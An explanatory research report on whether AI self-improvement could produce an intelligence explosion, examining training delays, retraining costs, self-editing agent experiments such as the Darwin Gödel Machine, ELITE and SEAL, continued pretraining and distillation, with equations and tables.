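Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, test the effect of a delay in a continuous model. An improvement adds to the research workforce only after a fixed time, D:

dA/dt = c × A(t)^(1−β) × [k × A(t − D)]^λ

The difficulty of finding new ideas depends on current capability, A(t), but the workforce depends on earlier capability, A(t − D). Any fixed delay D removes the singularity. If the delay is three months, what the workforce can do in the next three months depends entirely on capability levels that AI has already reached, so growth over that period must be finite. The same argument applies to each later three-month period.

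Even with a minimum generation time, growth can still be far faster than exponential. With the values of λ and β from Chan and colleagues and a three-month delay, the logarithm of capability eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. At that rate, an AI a million times as capable as the first would have a successor a trillion times as capable as the first little more than six months later.

Approaching that rate takes years, however. The table shows numerical solutions of the equation, with capability starting at 1. All three columns begin with a growth rate that, if constant, would double capability in 4.5 months.

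| Time from start | No delay | Three-month delay | Constant growth rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 months | 26 | 5 | 6 |
| 24 months | infinite since month 17 | about 50 | 40 |
| 36 months | | about 4,800 | 256 |
| 48 months | | about 200 million | 1,600 |

The singularity comes at 16.7 months here rather than 19 because growth accelerates during the first doubling, which therefore takes less than 4.5 months. By 16.7 months, capability in the delayed version has risen only about tenfold. The growth rate reaches ten times its initial value after 15 months without the delay and after about four years with it. A three-month delay is long compared with the initial doubling time of 4.5 months, and it matters more as progress accelerates because the AIs doing the research fall further behind the best AIs that exist.

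This effect is much larger than the theorem alone would suggest, but it comes from a simple model. The delayed version starts at a disadvantage because it assumes that capability did not grow at all in the previous three months. The delay also applies to every improvement and never gets shorter. Li and colleagues warn that their result does not cover a process that also has immediate feedback, which self-edits might provide. They offer their numbers as illustrations rather than forecasts.

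A one-off increase in the speed of progress could also be dangerous, even without further acceleration. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times as fast and kept it there, each year would bring a decade of progress at the human pace. The curve would keep the same basic shape, but companies and governments would have a tenth of the time to respond to each new capability. Ruling out a singularity doesn't ensure that human oversight keeps up, either. In one example from Li and colleagues, capability grows only exponentially and an ever larger share of the AI workforce moves to oversight, yet the ability to oversee AI grows at half the rate of capability and falls further behind.

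According to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Ord in July 2026, Ord thinks recursive self-improvement probably won't set off an intelligence explosion, with the emphasis on "probably".

### Reporting generation times

Growth rates and doubling times do not show how close the process is to its minimum generation time, so Ord suggests that governments might require frontier laboratories to report their generation times. The most important would be those for pretraining and for post-training with reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. If a laboratory's generation time fell from six months to six weeks, that would show that training limits it less than outsiders had assumed. If the time stayed at six months while capability growth accelerated, the gain per generation would have to be growing, which could not continue for long if the third premise is right.

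In a broader proposal, Chan and colleagues want policymakers to consider requiring standard reports to governments and outside auditors on how far training runs, experiments and other slow processes hold back progress. They write that existing reporting rules either do not adequately cover the use of AI in a company's own research or do not specify what to measure. Some companies publish figures voluntarily, but these are incomplete and hard to compare.

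A single reported generation time would be as easy to misread as a launch date. To calculate one, an auditor would need to know when the laboratory began planning each model, when training started and ended, when researchers first used the model, and which earlier models helped build it.

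## How much retraining slows an accelerating process

The three-month delay in Li and colleagues' model stays the same however capable the AI becomes, but a real laboratory could use some of its progress to make training faster. In Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), the researcher Tom Davidson concludes that progress would still accelerate, but more slowly than it would without retraining. He estimates that the process would take about 20% longer using one method and about three times as long using another. Forethought calls the work a rough research note and says it is less confident in the methods and conclusions.

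### One extra doubling

Davidson measures acceleration by N, the number of times software must double in efficiency before the pace of progress doubles. The smaller N is, the faster progress accelerates. His rough estimate is 5, but he thinks it could be as low as 2 or higher than 10.

This estimate ignores training. To include it, Davidson treats progress as two steps, in which researchers improve the software and the laboratory then trains a model with it. The pace doubles only when both steps take half as long. After N doublings, the research takes half as long, but the training takes as long as before. The laboratory therefore uses one more doubling to train an equally capable model with half the compute, in half the time, so the pace doubles after N + 1 doublings instead of N.

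Suppose research takes nine months, training takes three, and N is 5. After five doublings, research takes four and a half months and the full cycle takes seven and a half. A sixth doubling cuts training to a month and a half and the cycle to six months, half its original length. The algorithms are now 64 times as efficient, but the new model has only 32 times the effective compute because the other factor of two was used to halve the training time.

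How much the extra doubling slows the process depends on N. In the continuous model, dA/dt = k × A^r, the growth rate doubles each time A has doubled N = 1/(r − 1) times. For a given starting growth rate, the time until capability becomes infinite is proportional to N, so retraining lengthens that time by a fraction 1/N.

| N without retraining | N with retraining | Extra time |
| --- | --- | --- |
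| 10 | 11 | 10% |
| 5 | 6 | 20% |
| 2 | 3 | 50% |
| 1 | 2 | 100% |

Retraining slows progress most in the scenarios that would otherwise be the most explosive. With Chan and colleagues' estimate of r = 1.39, N is about 2.6, and retraining delays the point at which capability becomes infinite from 17 months to 23. With a fixed three-month delay in the same model, capability never became infinite. It still does in Davidson's version because training time halves whenever the pace doubles, so the generation time shrinks towards zero, as Ord's theorem requires for capability to become infinite.

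### A simulation of continuous retraining

Davidson's second method is a pair of spreadsheet models. Both begin just after a laboratory has used a 100-day run of 10²⁹ FLOP to train an AI that can do all AI research by itself. The laboratory then uses the chips from that run to improve the AI. In the model with retraining, half the chips are used to search for better algorithms and the other half to keep training the AI. As the algorithms improve, each FLOP of new training adds more effective compute, and the AI's research productivity rises in proportion to its total effective training compute. In the model without retraining, a better algorithm raises productivity immediately.

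The retraining version starts slowly because any new training is small compared with the 100 days already done. Total effective training compute rises from 10²⁹ FLOP to 1.6 × 10²⁹ after 60 days, 2.5 × 10²⁹ after 100 and 1.3 × 10³⁰ after 200. The total after 200 days is 13 times the starting one, although the note describes it as a hundredfold increase.

The next table shows how many months each version takes to reach infinite capability. Forethought uses this as a convenient end point but does not expect it in reality. The third column applies the N + 1 rule to the results without retraining.

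| N | No retraining | N + 1 rule | 30-day first run | 100-day first run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4.3 | 8 | 10 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 | 16 |
| 2 | 3 | 4.5 | not reported | 10 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Retraining makes the process take three to three and a half times as long if the first run lasts 100 days, and two to two and a half times as long if it lasts 30. Davidson concludes that an explosion is unlikely to finish within ten months unless training runs have already become much shorter when it begins, or the laboratory can greatly improve its AI without retraining.

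The comparison probably understates how much retraining slows progress. Davidson says that the version without retraining devotes all its chips to research, which should let it start twice as fast. Yet he also says that both versions start at the same speed, at which software would take 35 days to double with the first day's AI workforce. The threefold slowdown therefore comes only from waiting for training to take effect, and leaves out the research that the laboratory gives up by using half its chips for training.

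### Why the two methods disagree

According to Davidson, the N + 1 rule gives a much smaller delay than the spreadsheet because it assumes that training runs have been getting shorter all along. Under the rule, a three-month run has shrunk to nine days by the time progress is ten times as fast as today. The spreadsheet starts with progress about that fast but with a run that took 100 days, which suits a world in which AI takes over research suddenly, before laboratories have adapted. The rule is more suitable if AI takes over research gradually.

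Two equations capture the spreadsheet's behaviour for N = 3:

dR/dt = T / 60

dT/dt = R^1.5 / (2 × L)

R is the total research done so far and T is the total effective training compute, both relative to their starting values. L is the length of the first run, and time is in days. R^1.5 is the efficiency of the algorithms, and the 2 appears because only half the chips do training. The equations almost exactly match the spreadsheet's effective compute at 60, 100 and 200 days, but they reach infinity a little over a month earlier, probably because the spreadsheet advances in coarse steps.

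Solving them for other lengths of the first run gives these results:

| Length of first run | Months to infinite capability | Compared with no retraining |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No retraining | 3.9 | |
| 10 days | 5.3 | 1.3 times as long |
| 30 days | 8.7 | 2.2 times |
| 100 days | 14.9 | 3.8 times |
| 180 days | 19.2 | 4.9 times |

With a ten-day first run, the slowdown is 34%, almost the same as the 33% that the N + 1 rule gives for N = 3. This supports Davidson's explanation. The two methods model retraining the same way but assume different amounts of training for the first automated researcher. If training it took all the chips 100 days, half of those chips would need a long time to add much more training, whereas after a ten-day run they could soon exceed the original amount.

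Recent practice looks more like the spreadsheet. Training runs have been getting longer, and Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* projects that on this trend the longest will reach a year around 2029, with a 90% interval from 2026 to 2036. If Thompson's dates for GPT-6 Astra are right, its pretraining took about six months, as in the last row of the table. So far, developers have used better algorithms to train more capable models rather than to finish sooner.

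### What the estimates leave out

The N + 1 rule is too pessimistic in assuming that research and training happen one after the other, because a laboratory can keep improving its algorithms while a model trains. Davidson acknowledges this, and the spreadsheet allows the two to overlap. Overlap does not remove the delay, because the AIs doing research during a training run still belong to the previous generation.

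The rule is too optimistic if a run that needs half as much arithmetic takes more than half as long. Davidson assumes that the laboratory can spread the work over its chips well enough to avoid this, and says that retraining could otherwise slow an explosion much more. The assumption can fail, as it did for one Microsoft AI design that needed slightly less arithmetic but took longer to train. If halving a run took two doublings of efficiency instead of one, N would rise by 2. For N = 5, the extra time would then be 40%. If part of the run could not be shortened, no number of doublings would be enough to keep halving it.

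Neither method includes improvements to existing models. Forethought considers the version without retraining the right one for better prompts and tools, more efficient ways of running a model, and perhaps fine-tuning (a short round of further training). A real laboratory would both train new models and improve existing ones, so its progress should fall somewhere between the two versions. It would be close to the faster version only if improvements to existing models could keep producing large gains.

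The spreadsheet also overestimates what the half of the chips used for retraining can achieve. Despite the note's title, its retraining version never trains a model from scratch. It keeps the first AI, which was trained with 10²⁹ FLOP, and adds more training every day. In practice, a new design often can't use the old weights, so the laboratory has to start training from scratch.

According to the equations, retraining from scratch could slow early progress substantially. Suppose the laboratory waits 60 days for better algorithms, then starts a new model from scratch on half its chips. The algorithms are by then 2.8 times as efficient as at the start, but the new model still needs another 71 days to match the original. The laboratory therefore has no better model to do its research until after day 131. By that day, the AI in continuous training has four times its original effective compute.

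Davidson mentions that Ege Erdil, a researcher who is sceptical of a long software intelligence explosion, made a version of the spreadsheet in which every model starts from scratch, but the note doesn't give its results. Starting from scratch should become less of a disadvantage as algorithms improve, because matching the old model then takes less compute. With algorithms a thousand times as efficient, half the chips could repeat a 100-day run in under five hours, if the work could be divided finely enough among them.

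### Why laboratories might shorten their runs

Eth and Davidson (2025) argue in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that training would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it. They write that the length of a training run is a compromise between finishing early and other aims, such as making good use of a limited budget. When progress is very fast, a new model soon becomes outdated, so a laboratory has a much stronger reason to finish early.

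In their example, training runs initially take two months, and then algorithms become 30 times as efficient. The laboratory could use the whole gain to train a more powerful model in another two months. Or it could cut the run to a third of its length, about 20 days, and still have a tenfold gain left for capability. The second option uses about a third of the gain, measured in doublings, for speed, which is the share the N + 1 rule requires for N = 2.

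If each run takes a fraction k of the time of the previous one, the total time for any number of runs is never more than:

total time = first run / (1 − k)

With a first run of two months, Eth and Davidson get a total of 20 months for k = 0.9 and eight months for k = 0.75. A minimum run length would matter only late in either series. If every run took at least a week, a laboratory with k = 0.75 would complete eight runs in about seven months before reaching the minimum, and one with k = 0.9 would complete 21 runs in about a year and a half.

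The sum covers only the training, not how much better each model is. Efficiency gains that the laboratory uses to shorten a run can't also be used to improve capability. An explosion requires the remaining gains to be large enough for progress to accelerate. Eth and Davidson acknowledge that this may be impossible, because keeping progress accelerating might not leave enough spare efficiency to make each run shorter than the last.

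Sevilla and colleagues' formula supports the argument about incentives. The longest worthwhile run is 1/g, where g is the pace of progress, so it halves whenever that pace doubles, as the N + 1 rule assumes. However, the incentive to shorten runs arrives late. A laboratory racing to build the first fully automated researcher has good reason to train that model for a long time, since more training makes it more capable. The laboratory would then begin the explosion with the same large investment in one model that makes retraining slow in the spreadsheet.

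### How larger forecasts treat training time

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, add the N + 1 rule to a simulation that randomly samples its uncertain parameters. The rule made almost no difference. The chance that an explosion compresses at least three years of AI progress into one year was 57% with retraining and 56% without. For ten years of progress, it was 19% with retraining and 17% without. Part of the reason is that progress slows in many of the simulated cases, and the rule then allows longer training runs, which makes the slowdown gentler.

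The parameters also made a large effect unlikely. The paper gives 5 as its rough median for N, but its own central values imply a much weaker acceleration. They are 1.2 for the returns to software research, where anything above 1 means acceleration, and 0.3 for how much extra parallel labour helps. Together they give:

N = 1 / (0.3 × (1 − 1/1.2)) = 20

Raising N from 20 to 21 adds only 5%. Even the most explosive values in the simulation give an N of about 2.3. The simulation also begins with a sudden jump in the pace of software progress, eightfold in the median case. Davidson and Houlden say their estimate of this jump allows for training time, but they do not model the long first run that caused most of the delay in the spreadsheet. Their result therefore shows that the N + 1 rule has little effect under these assumptions, but it is not good evidence that retraining has little effect in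 general.

*AI 2027*, the best-known forecast of a fast intelligence explosion, leaves out training time. The scenario, published in April 2025, describes AI taking over AI research during 2027. Its supporting analysis, *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), estimates how long human researchers with a fixed stock of chips would need to get from one milestone to the next, then adjusts for how much AI speeds up the work. For example, it estimates that humans alone would need 19 years to get from an AI that matches the best human researcher to one that is vastly better. With AI making progress 25 times as fast at the start and 250 times as fast at the end, this step would take less than four months. The last step, to superintelligence in every field, would take humans 95 years and AI about two months.

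This method speeds up everything in those years by the same factor, including training. At 250 times the human pace, a three-month training run would have to finish in about nine hours. Kokotajlo and Lifland answer a general version of this objection by pointing out that AI could choose far better experiments, so progress could speed up greatly even if each experiment took as long as before. That reply is reasonable for research, but a laboratory that finds a better algorithm still has to train a model with it.

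They write that improved algorithms can be "almost immediately applied to train better AIs". A footnote adds that after AI masters coding, the laboratory in the scenario generally keeps training its existing models, sometimes after distilling them into a new design, rather than retraining from scratch. The footnote also cites Davidson's note for the view that retraining is unlikely to decide whether an explosion happens. The note supports that view but also finds that retraining could make an explosion much slower. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), each doubling in the *AI 2027* model took about 0.7 times as long as the one before, which corresponds to an N of about 2. In Davidson's spreadsheet, retraining after a 100-day run lengthens the explosion in that case from three months to ten. The two models have different starting speeds and end points, so this is only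 a rough guide to how much the forecast might change.

The AI Futures Model, which the same group released in December 2025, is more detailed and generally predicts a slower explosion. In its median case, with better research judgement alone, each doubling would take 20% longer than the last, so progress would not accelerate. The model assigns fixed shares of the laboratory's chips to training, experiments and running AI coders. It includes no delay for training. When software efficiency rises, the best AI model's effective compute rises at the same moment, as if the laboratory had already trained a model with the new algorithms. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes a later revision with slightly shorter timelines.

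The group knows about the problem. In a discussion below *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, one developer considers letting the model set the length of training runs, and says that software efficiency at the start of a run is probably what matters. Including this would make the model harder to solve. Daniel Kokotajlo, who also worked on the model, wants to think more about steps that must happen in sequence, because the model assumes that compute for experiments is the main limit.

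Leaving out the retraining delay matters little while progress is slow. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the newest ones are 1.7 times as efficient as those in a model that has just finished a six-month training run. At ten times that pace, they would be 243 times as efficient. The error is therefore largest in the fastest simulated explosions, where a laboratory would also have most reason to shorten its runs.

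## Improvements that need no new training run

Retraining would delay progress much less if, contrary to the first premise, large gains in capability did not need a new training run. Self-edits, which can take effect within seconds or minutes, are the most direct test of this premise.

### Which changes take effect soonest

The table lists the main kinds of change, roughly from fastest to slowest. Inference means running a finished model to produce answers.

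| What changes | How it works | When the changed system can start on the next improvement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt | The AI rewrites the instructions it receives with each task | With the next request, seconds later |
| Memory | The AI saves notes or procedures to read before later tasks | With the next task |
| Computation per answer | The model reasons for longer, or makes several attempts and keeps one | At once, but each answer then needs more time or more chips |
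| Tools and scaffold | The AI rewrites the program that runs the model | After some minutes of writing and checking code |
| Small weight update | A little extra training adjusts the model | After half a minute to a few minutes for small models |
| Cheaper inference | New software runs the same model at lower cost | After someone has written and tested the software, perhaps hours or weeks later |

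Some agents change themselves during a task. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which builds new tools for itself while fixing software.

A laboratory can easily use more computation per answer, but with a fixed stock of chips it then gets fewer answers. Extra attempts at a problem help only if there is a way to pick out the good ones. In *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026) ran 30 coding agents from one model family on 55 real software problems. Most of the agents failed on each of 23 problems, so a majority vote would have failed on those too.

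The times in the table do not include testing whether a change helped. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) reviews self-improving systems and concludes that, without outside feedback, models often cannot correct their own reasoning and may make it worse. Most systems therefore test each new version on tasks with known answers, which can take far longer than making the change.

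### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The best-known experiment of this kind is the Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). A Gödel machine is a theoretical AI that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impractical for real systems, so the Darwin version tries each change and measures the result.

The system keeps an archive of coding agents, which starts with a single simple one. Each round has four steps:

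1. The system picks an agent from the archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task the agent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. The agent writes that improvement into its own code.
4. The new agent attempts 10 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems in open-source software. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive and attempts 50 more.

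The underlying model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stayed the same. The first agent had only a command line and a file editor that could only replace whole files. Later agents could view and change parts of a file, and they made several attempts at a task and used another model call to choose the best. After 80 rounds, the top score rose from 20.0% to 50.0%, about level with the best open-source agent designed by people.

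The run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. Two rounds ran in parallel, so each took roughly eight hours. Testing one agent on 60 tasks cost about $350, and just over half of the new agents got past the first 10 tasks. By these figures, testing accounted for about $17,000 of the total, not counting the extra tests given to the strongest agents.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues also tested whether the agents' growing skill made them better at improving themselves. When the original agent made all the edits, the score reached only 39.0%, and progress tapered off early. The full system scored 11 points higher, which suggests that some of its improvement was recursive. A version that kept only the latest agent reached 23.0%, because one bad edit made every later improvement harder.

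### A faster successor

*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes ELITE, a system that evolves agents without the slowest step, which is running each new version on benchmark tasks. In each generation, the agent proposes seven improvements and builds each one separately. It then compares the code, decides which ideas fit together and writes them into a single new version. Automatic checks confirm that the new version runs and its tools respond, but they don't measure how good it is.

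The next table compares ELITE with the Darwin Gödel Machine and its successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which evaluates an agent partly by how well its descendants perform. All three started from the same scaffold and used the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The two older systems used 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro to guide their search. They did not use SWE-bench Verified or Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, during the search.

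| System | Test attempts during the search | Hours | Cost | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting agent | | | | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 810 | 43.2 | $45 | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 800 | 15.7 | $30 | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% |
| ELITE | 0 | 4.9 | $8 | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% |

ELITE completed ten generations in 4.9 hours, about half an hour each. It nearly matched the two older systems on SWE-bench Pro and beat them on the other benchmarks, where they gained almost nothing. Much of what the older systems learned was apparently specific to the 60 tasks they practised on. In the 2025 experiment, by contrast, the best agent from SWE-bench also doubled its score on Polyglot, from 14.2% to 28.9%.

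Some checking is still necessary. When Ren and colleagues removed the automatic checks, the average score on the three benchmarks fell to 52.0%, below the starting agent's 62.7%. Even with the checks, an accepted update sometimes made the agent worse. An AI that skips performance tests can run many more rounds, but it has no direct way to notice a decline.

### A model that writes its own training data

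A model's edits to itself can also change its weights. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a system in which a model writes the material for its own fine-tuning. In the main experiment, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, read a short passage and listed facts that follow from it. Brief fine-tuning on this list adjusted a small set of added weights. The model then had to answer questions about the passage without seeing it.

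The researchers rewarded the model for lists that led to better answers. The model wrote five lists for each of 50 passages, and the researchers tried each list three times, for a total of 750 small training runs. They kept the best list for each passage and trained the model to write more like it. Fine-tuning and testing took 30 to 45 seconds per list, and a full round took about six hours on two H100 chips.

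| Material for fine-tuning | Correct answers without the passage |
| --- | --- |
| None | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% |
| The passage and the model's own list, before reward training | 39.7% |
| The passage and a list by GPT-4.1, a much larger model | 46.3% |
| The passage and the model's own list, after two rounds | 47.0% |

The model had learned to write better study notes than GPT-4.1 for this purpose, but further rounds helped less and less. Learning one passage after another also made the model gradually forget the earlier ones, which is a serious obstacle to replacing a training run with a long series of small updates. The experiment also measured how well the model remembered facts, which is very different from improving its ability to do AI research.

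According to *Recursive Self-Editing* (2026), SEAL discards the adapted weights after each episode and keeps only the skill of writing the notes. *Recursive Self-Editing* uses a more direct method: a model writes a program that changes its weights, and the changed model writes the next edit. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) reports that a model with 27 billion weights examined its own mistakes and changed the weights responsible for them in a single conversation, with no training. The edit made it 6.6 percentage points more accurate on 490 problems it had not seen. This one gain does not show whether later edits would add as much.

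### How large the gains are

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson and three co-authors, December 2023) gives the best-known general estimate of these gains. It reviews published results on prompting, tools, scaffolds, ways of choosing between answers, and fine-tuning on generated data. For each technique, it estimates how much more training compute would have raised the score by the same amount. Most techniques were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

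If algorithms improve threefold a year, a fivefold gain equals about a year and a half of progress. But each estimate applied to tasks that suited the technique, so the gains can't simply be multiplied. Developers have since trained many models to reason step by step and use tools, so a clever prompt can now add less.

The newer experiments report benchmark scores instead of equivalent compute, but they allow a rough comparison of the gains from better scaffolds and better models. In 2025, the simple starting agent solved 20.0% of its sample from SWE-bench Verified, and two weeks of self-edits raised this to 50.0%. In Ren and colleagues' experiment, the starting agent used the newer DeepSeek model and solved 64.0% of a different sample before making any edits. ELITE then added 9.3 points. On these figures, the newer model raised the score more than all the self-edits did in either experiment.

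A better model doesn't always help by itself, though. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved only 19.0% of 200 tasks in Zhang, Hu and colleagues' starting agent, but 59.5% with the scaffold that the older Claude model had evolved. Self-edits can therefore make a successor more useful from the start, even if they cannot replace a new model.

### Do the gains run out?

The main objection to fast self-improvement by self-edits is Ord's: a fixed model soon runs out of useful changes, because the fastest loops improve only a small part of what makes an AI good at research. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues put the argument in mathematical form:

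total gain over all rounds ≤ B − V₀

V₀ is the quality of the starting system and B is the highest quality that any scaffold could achieve with that model. If V₀ is 60% and B is 90%, all future rounds together can add at most 30 points, so the gains per round must eventually shrink towards zero.

The proof is simple, but it assumes that the ceiling exists and stays fixed. Even under a fixed ceiling, progress can speed up for a while. For example, an agent might write a tool for testing code and then find improvements it previously could not check. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* therefore warns auditors not to treat a fixed model as proof of steady behaviour.

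Measured gains do tend to shrink:

- In one ELITE run, the first accepted update raised the score on SWE-bench Pro from 60.0% to 81.7%, and the next four together added only five points.
- SEAL gained most in its first two rounds.
- When Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues gave coding agents four attempts to revise their solutions, the gain from each extra round shrank towards zero.

In 401 real development sessions with AI agents, the amount of code changed fell from one revision to the next. The fixed model may not be the cause, because 9,395 sessions by programmers from before AI tools showed the same pattern. Both declines may occur because people and machines fix the easy problems first. These agents were also revising their answers, not their own scaffolds.

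Benchmark scores exaggerate the levelling off too, because they cannot exceed 100%. Going from 98% to 99% adds one point but halves the number of failures. Many experiments also begin with a deliberately crude agent, so the first few edits add features that any good programmer would have included. When ELITE instead started from an established agent running on Claude Opus 5.5, the score kept rising, from 71.7% to 73.3% after one accepted update, 80.0% after three and 83.3% after six. With only 60 tasks, however, the first gain came from solving one more task.

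A self-improving system might escape the pattern by getting better at finding improvements. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the procedure that proposes edits to the agents, and the agents could not change it. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let agents rewrite that procedure. Agents developed on reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots invented persistent memory and ways to track their own performance. The researchers then used the evolved procedures to improve agents that grade mathematics solutions. In 50 rounds, the evolved procedures produced substantial gains, while the original procedure typically produced none.

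This is evidence of recursive improvement, but part of the gain came from fixing a basic mistake in the original grading agent, which scored zero because it gave its answers in the wrong format. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say that their results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement".

The evidence suggests that gains level off, at least within the hours or days these experiments lasted. It supports the first premise, but not strongly enough to rule out a longer series of gains from a more capable model. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose a better test, which they have not run. It would keep the model fixed, add one scaffold capability at a time, and measure both the gain per round and which tasks the agent can solve at all.

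### More workers from the same model

More efficient inference avoids the objection because it can speed up research even if the model never becomes more capable. If a laboratory halves the compute needed to run its model, the same chips can do twice as much work as soon as the new software is in place. Ord calls this kind of growth a "labour explosion" to distinguish it from growth in intelligence.

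Doubling the number of workers does not double the pace of research, because they duplicate each other's work and wait for the same experiments. Davidson and Houlden use an exponent of 0.3 for the benefit of extra parallel labour. At that value, ten times as many copies would double the pace of research (10^0.3 is about 2), and a hundred times as many would quadruple it. Running each copy faster could help more, because it shortens work that has to happen in sequence.

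Forethought does not estimate how much cheaper inference could become. With fixed weights, the savings must also eventually run out. Storing each weight in four bits instead of 16 cuts the memory it needs by three quarters, but a laboratory can't repeat that step many times before the model loses accuracy. Chip utilisation can't exceed 100%. Larger savings usually require training a smaller or redesigned model.

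## Building a successor from an existing model

A laboratory that wants a better model can edit the old one or start again from random weights. It can also continue pretraining the existing weights on new data, give the same pretrained model a new round of post-training, or train a different network on the old model's outputs. These last three options still require a training run, but several developers have finished such runs in days or weeks.

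### Training the same weights further

Continued pretraining resumes next-token prediction from an existing model's weights. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek used it to switch a model to sparse attention. With this design, the model processes each token using only 2,048 selected earlier tokens instead of all of them. Engineers first trained a small component that selects those tokens, with all the old weights frozen. They then trained the whole network on 944 billion tokens, about 6% of the 14.8 trillion used to pretrain DeepSeek-V3 from scratch. Developers can therefore reuse old weights after some design changes, at least when most of the network keeps its shape.

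According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), training on each trillion tokens took 3.7 days on 2,048 chips. At that speed, the continued pretraining would have taken 3.5 days, although its very long text sequences probably slowed it down.

Sparse attention made the model cheaper to run on long texts, but with the old post-training strategy it performed about as well as its predecessor. DeepSeek then spent more than 10% as much on post-training as on pretraining, compared with 0.2% for DeepSeek-V3 a year earlier. The final model performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.

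A laboratory can also build a successor by repeating or extending the later training stages, without pretraining again. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that a 32-billion-parameter model took 47 days to pretrain and nine days to post-train, even though the team ran each post-training stage several times with different settings. Another 21 days of reinforcement learning on 224 chips then produced an improved version, Olmo 3.1, using about 11% as many chip-days as the pretraining.

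The table adds two reports from late 2026. The K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026) covers a family of open models, the largest with 375 billion parameters. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a model for Indian languages. Some of the chip-day figures are the reported times multiplied by the number of chips.

| Model | Stage | Days | Chip-days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Pretraining from scratch | 54 | 111,000 |
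| Olmo 3 32B | Pretraining from scratch | 47 | 43,000 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Continued pretraining | about 3.5 (estimate) | about 7,100 (estimate) |
| Indian-language model | Continued pretraining | not reported | 1,460 |
| Indian-language model | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | not reported | 750 |
| Olmo 3 32B | First post-training | 9 | not reported |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Further reinforcement learning | 21 | 4,700 |
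| K2-Horizon 375B | Post-training | 13.3 | not reported |

These figures understate the full effort. Those for the Indian-language model, for instance, exclude tests, retries and discarded runs. They are still evidence against the strong version of the first premise, that large gains need new pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which was probably an update of this kind, also gained almost as much on one test as the major release before it had.

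The weaker claim still holds that large gains need some training. Post-training also depends on what the pretrained model already knows, so a lab may gain less from each new round on the same base model. None of these reports follows one base model through enough rounds to show when that happens.

### How distillation works

A larger network, or one with a very different layout, cannot take over the old weights. Distillation can still pass on what the old model learned. In ordinary pretraining, the student sees only the word that actually came next in a document. In distillation, it sees the probability that the teacher gives to every possible next token, and its loss at each position is:

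loss = −Σ q(a) × log r(a)

Here q(a) is the teacher's probability for token a, r(a) is the student's, and the sum runs over all tokens. Suppose the text so far is "The cat sat on the", and the teacher gives "mat" 60%, "rug" 30% and "floor" 10%. A student that gives them 50%, 30% and 20% has a loss of 0.94. The lowest possible loss is 0.90, which the student reaches only by matching the teacher exactly.

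The student can also train on text the teacher has written. If the teacher writes "mat" 60% of the time, the average loss over many samples is the same as before, but each sample carries less information. This method needs no access to the teacher's probabilities, so a company can use it on a competitor's model. According to *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), US agencies reported that the Chinese company Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. K3 came out in July 2026, less than eight weeks after Fable 5's launch.

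In a third method, on-policy distillation, the student generates the text and the teacher scores each token, so training corrects the mistakes the student actually makes.

The cost depends greatly on whether it includes the teacher's own training. A simplified version of the formula that Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, use is:

total FLOP ≈ 6 × N_S × D_S + 2 × N_T × D_S + 6 × N_T × D_T

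N_S and N_T are the numbers of parameters in the student and the teacher, and D_S and D_T are the numbers of tokens they train on. The three terms are the compute needed to train the student, run the teacher on the student's training text, and train the teacher.

Training a student with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens takes 6 × 10²² FLOP, and running a teacher with 100 billion parameters on those tokens takes 2 × 10²³. The total is about 4% of the 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP needed to train the teacher on ten trillion tokens. A laboratory that has to train the teacher first therefore uses 24 times as much compute in total as one that already has it.

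### When distillation beats ordinary training

Busbridge and colleagues trained teachers and students with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens. They fitted a scaling law that predicts a student's error to within about 1%:

L_S = L_T + g × (A / N_S^α + B / D_S^β)^γ

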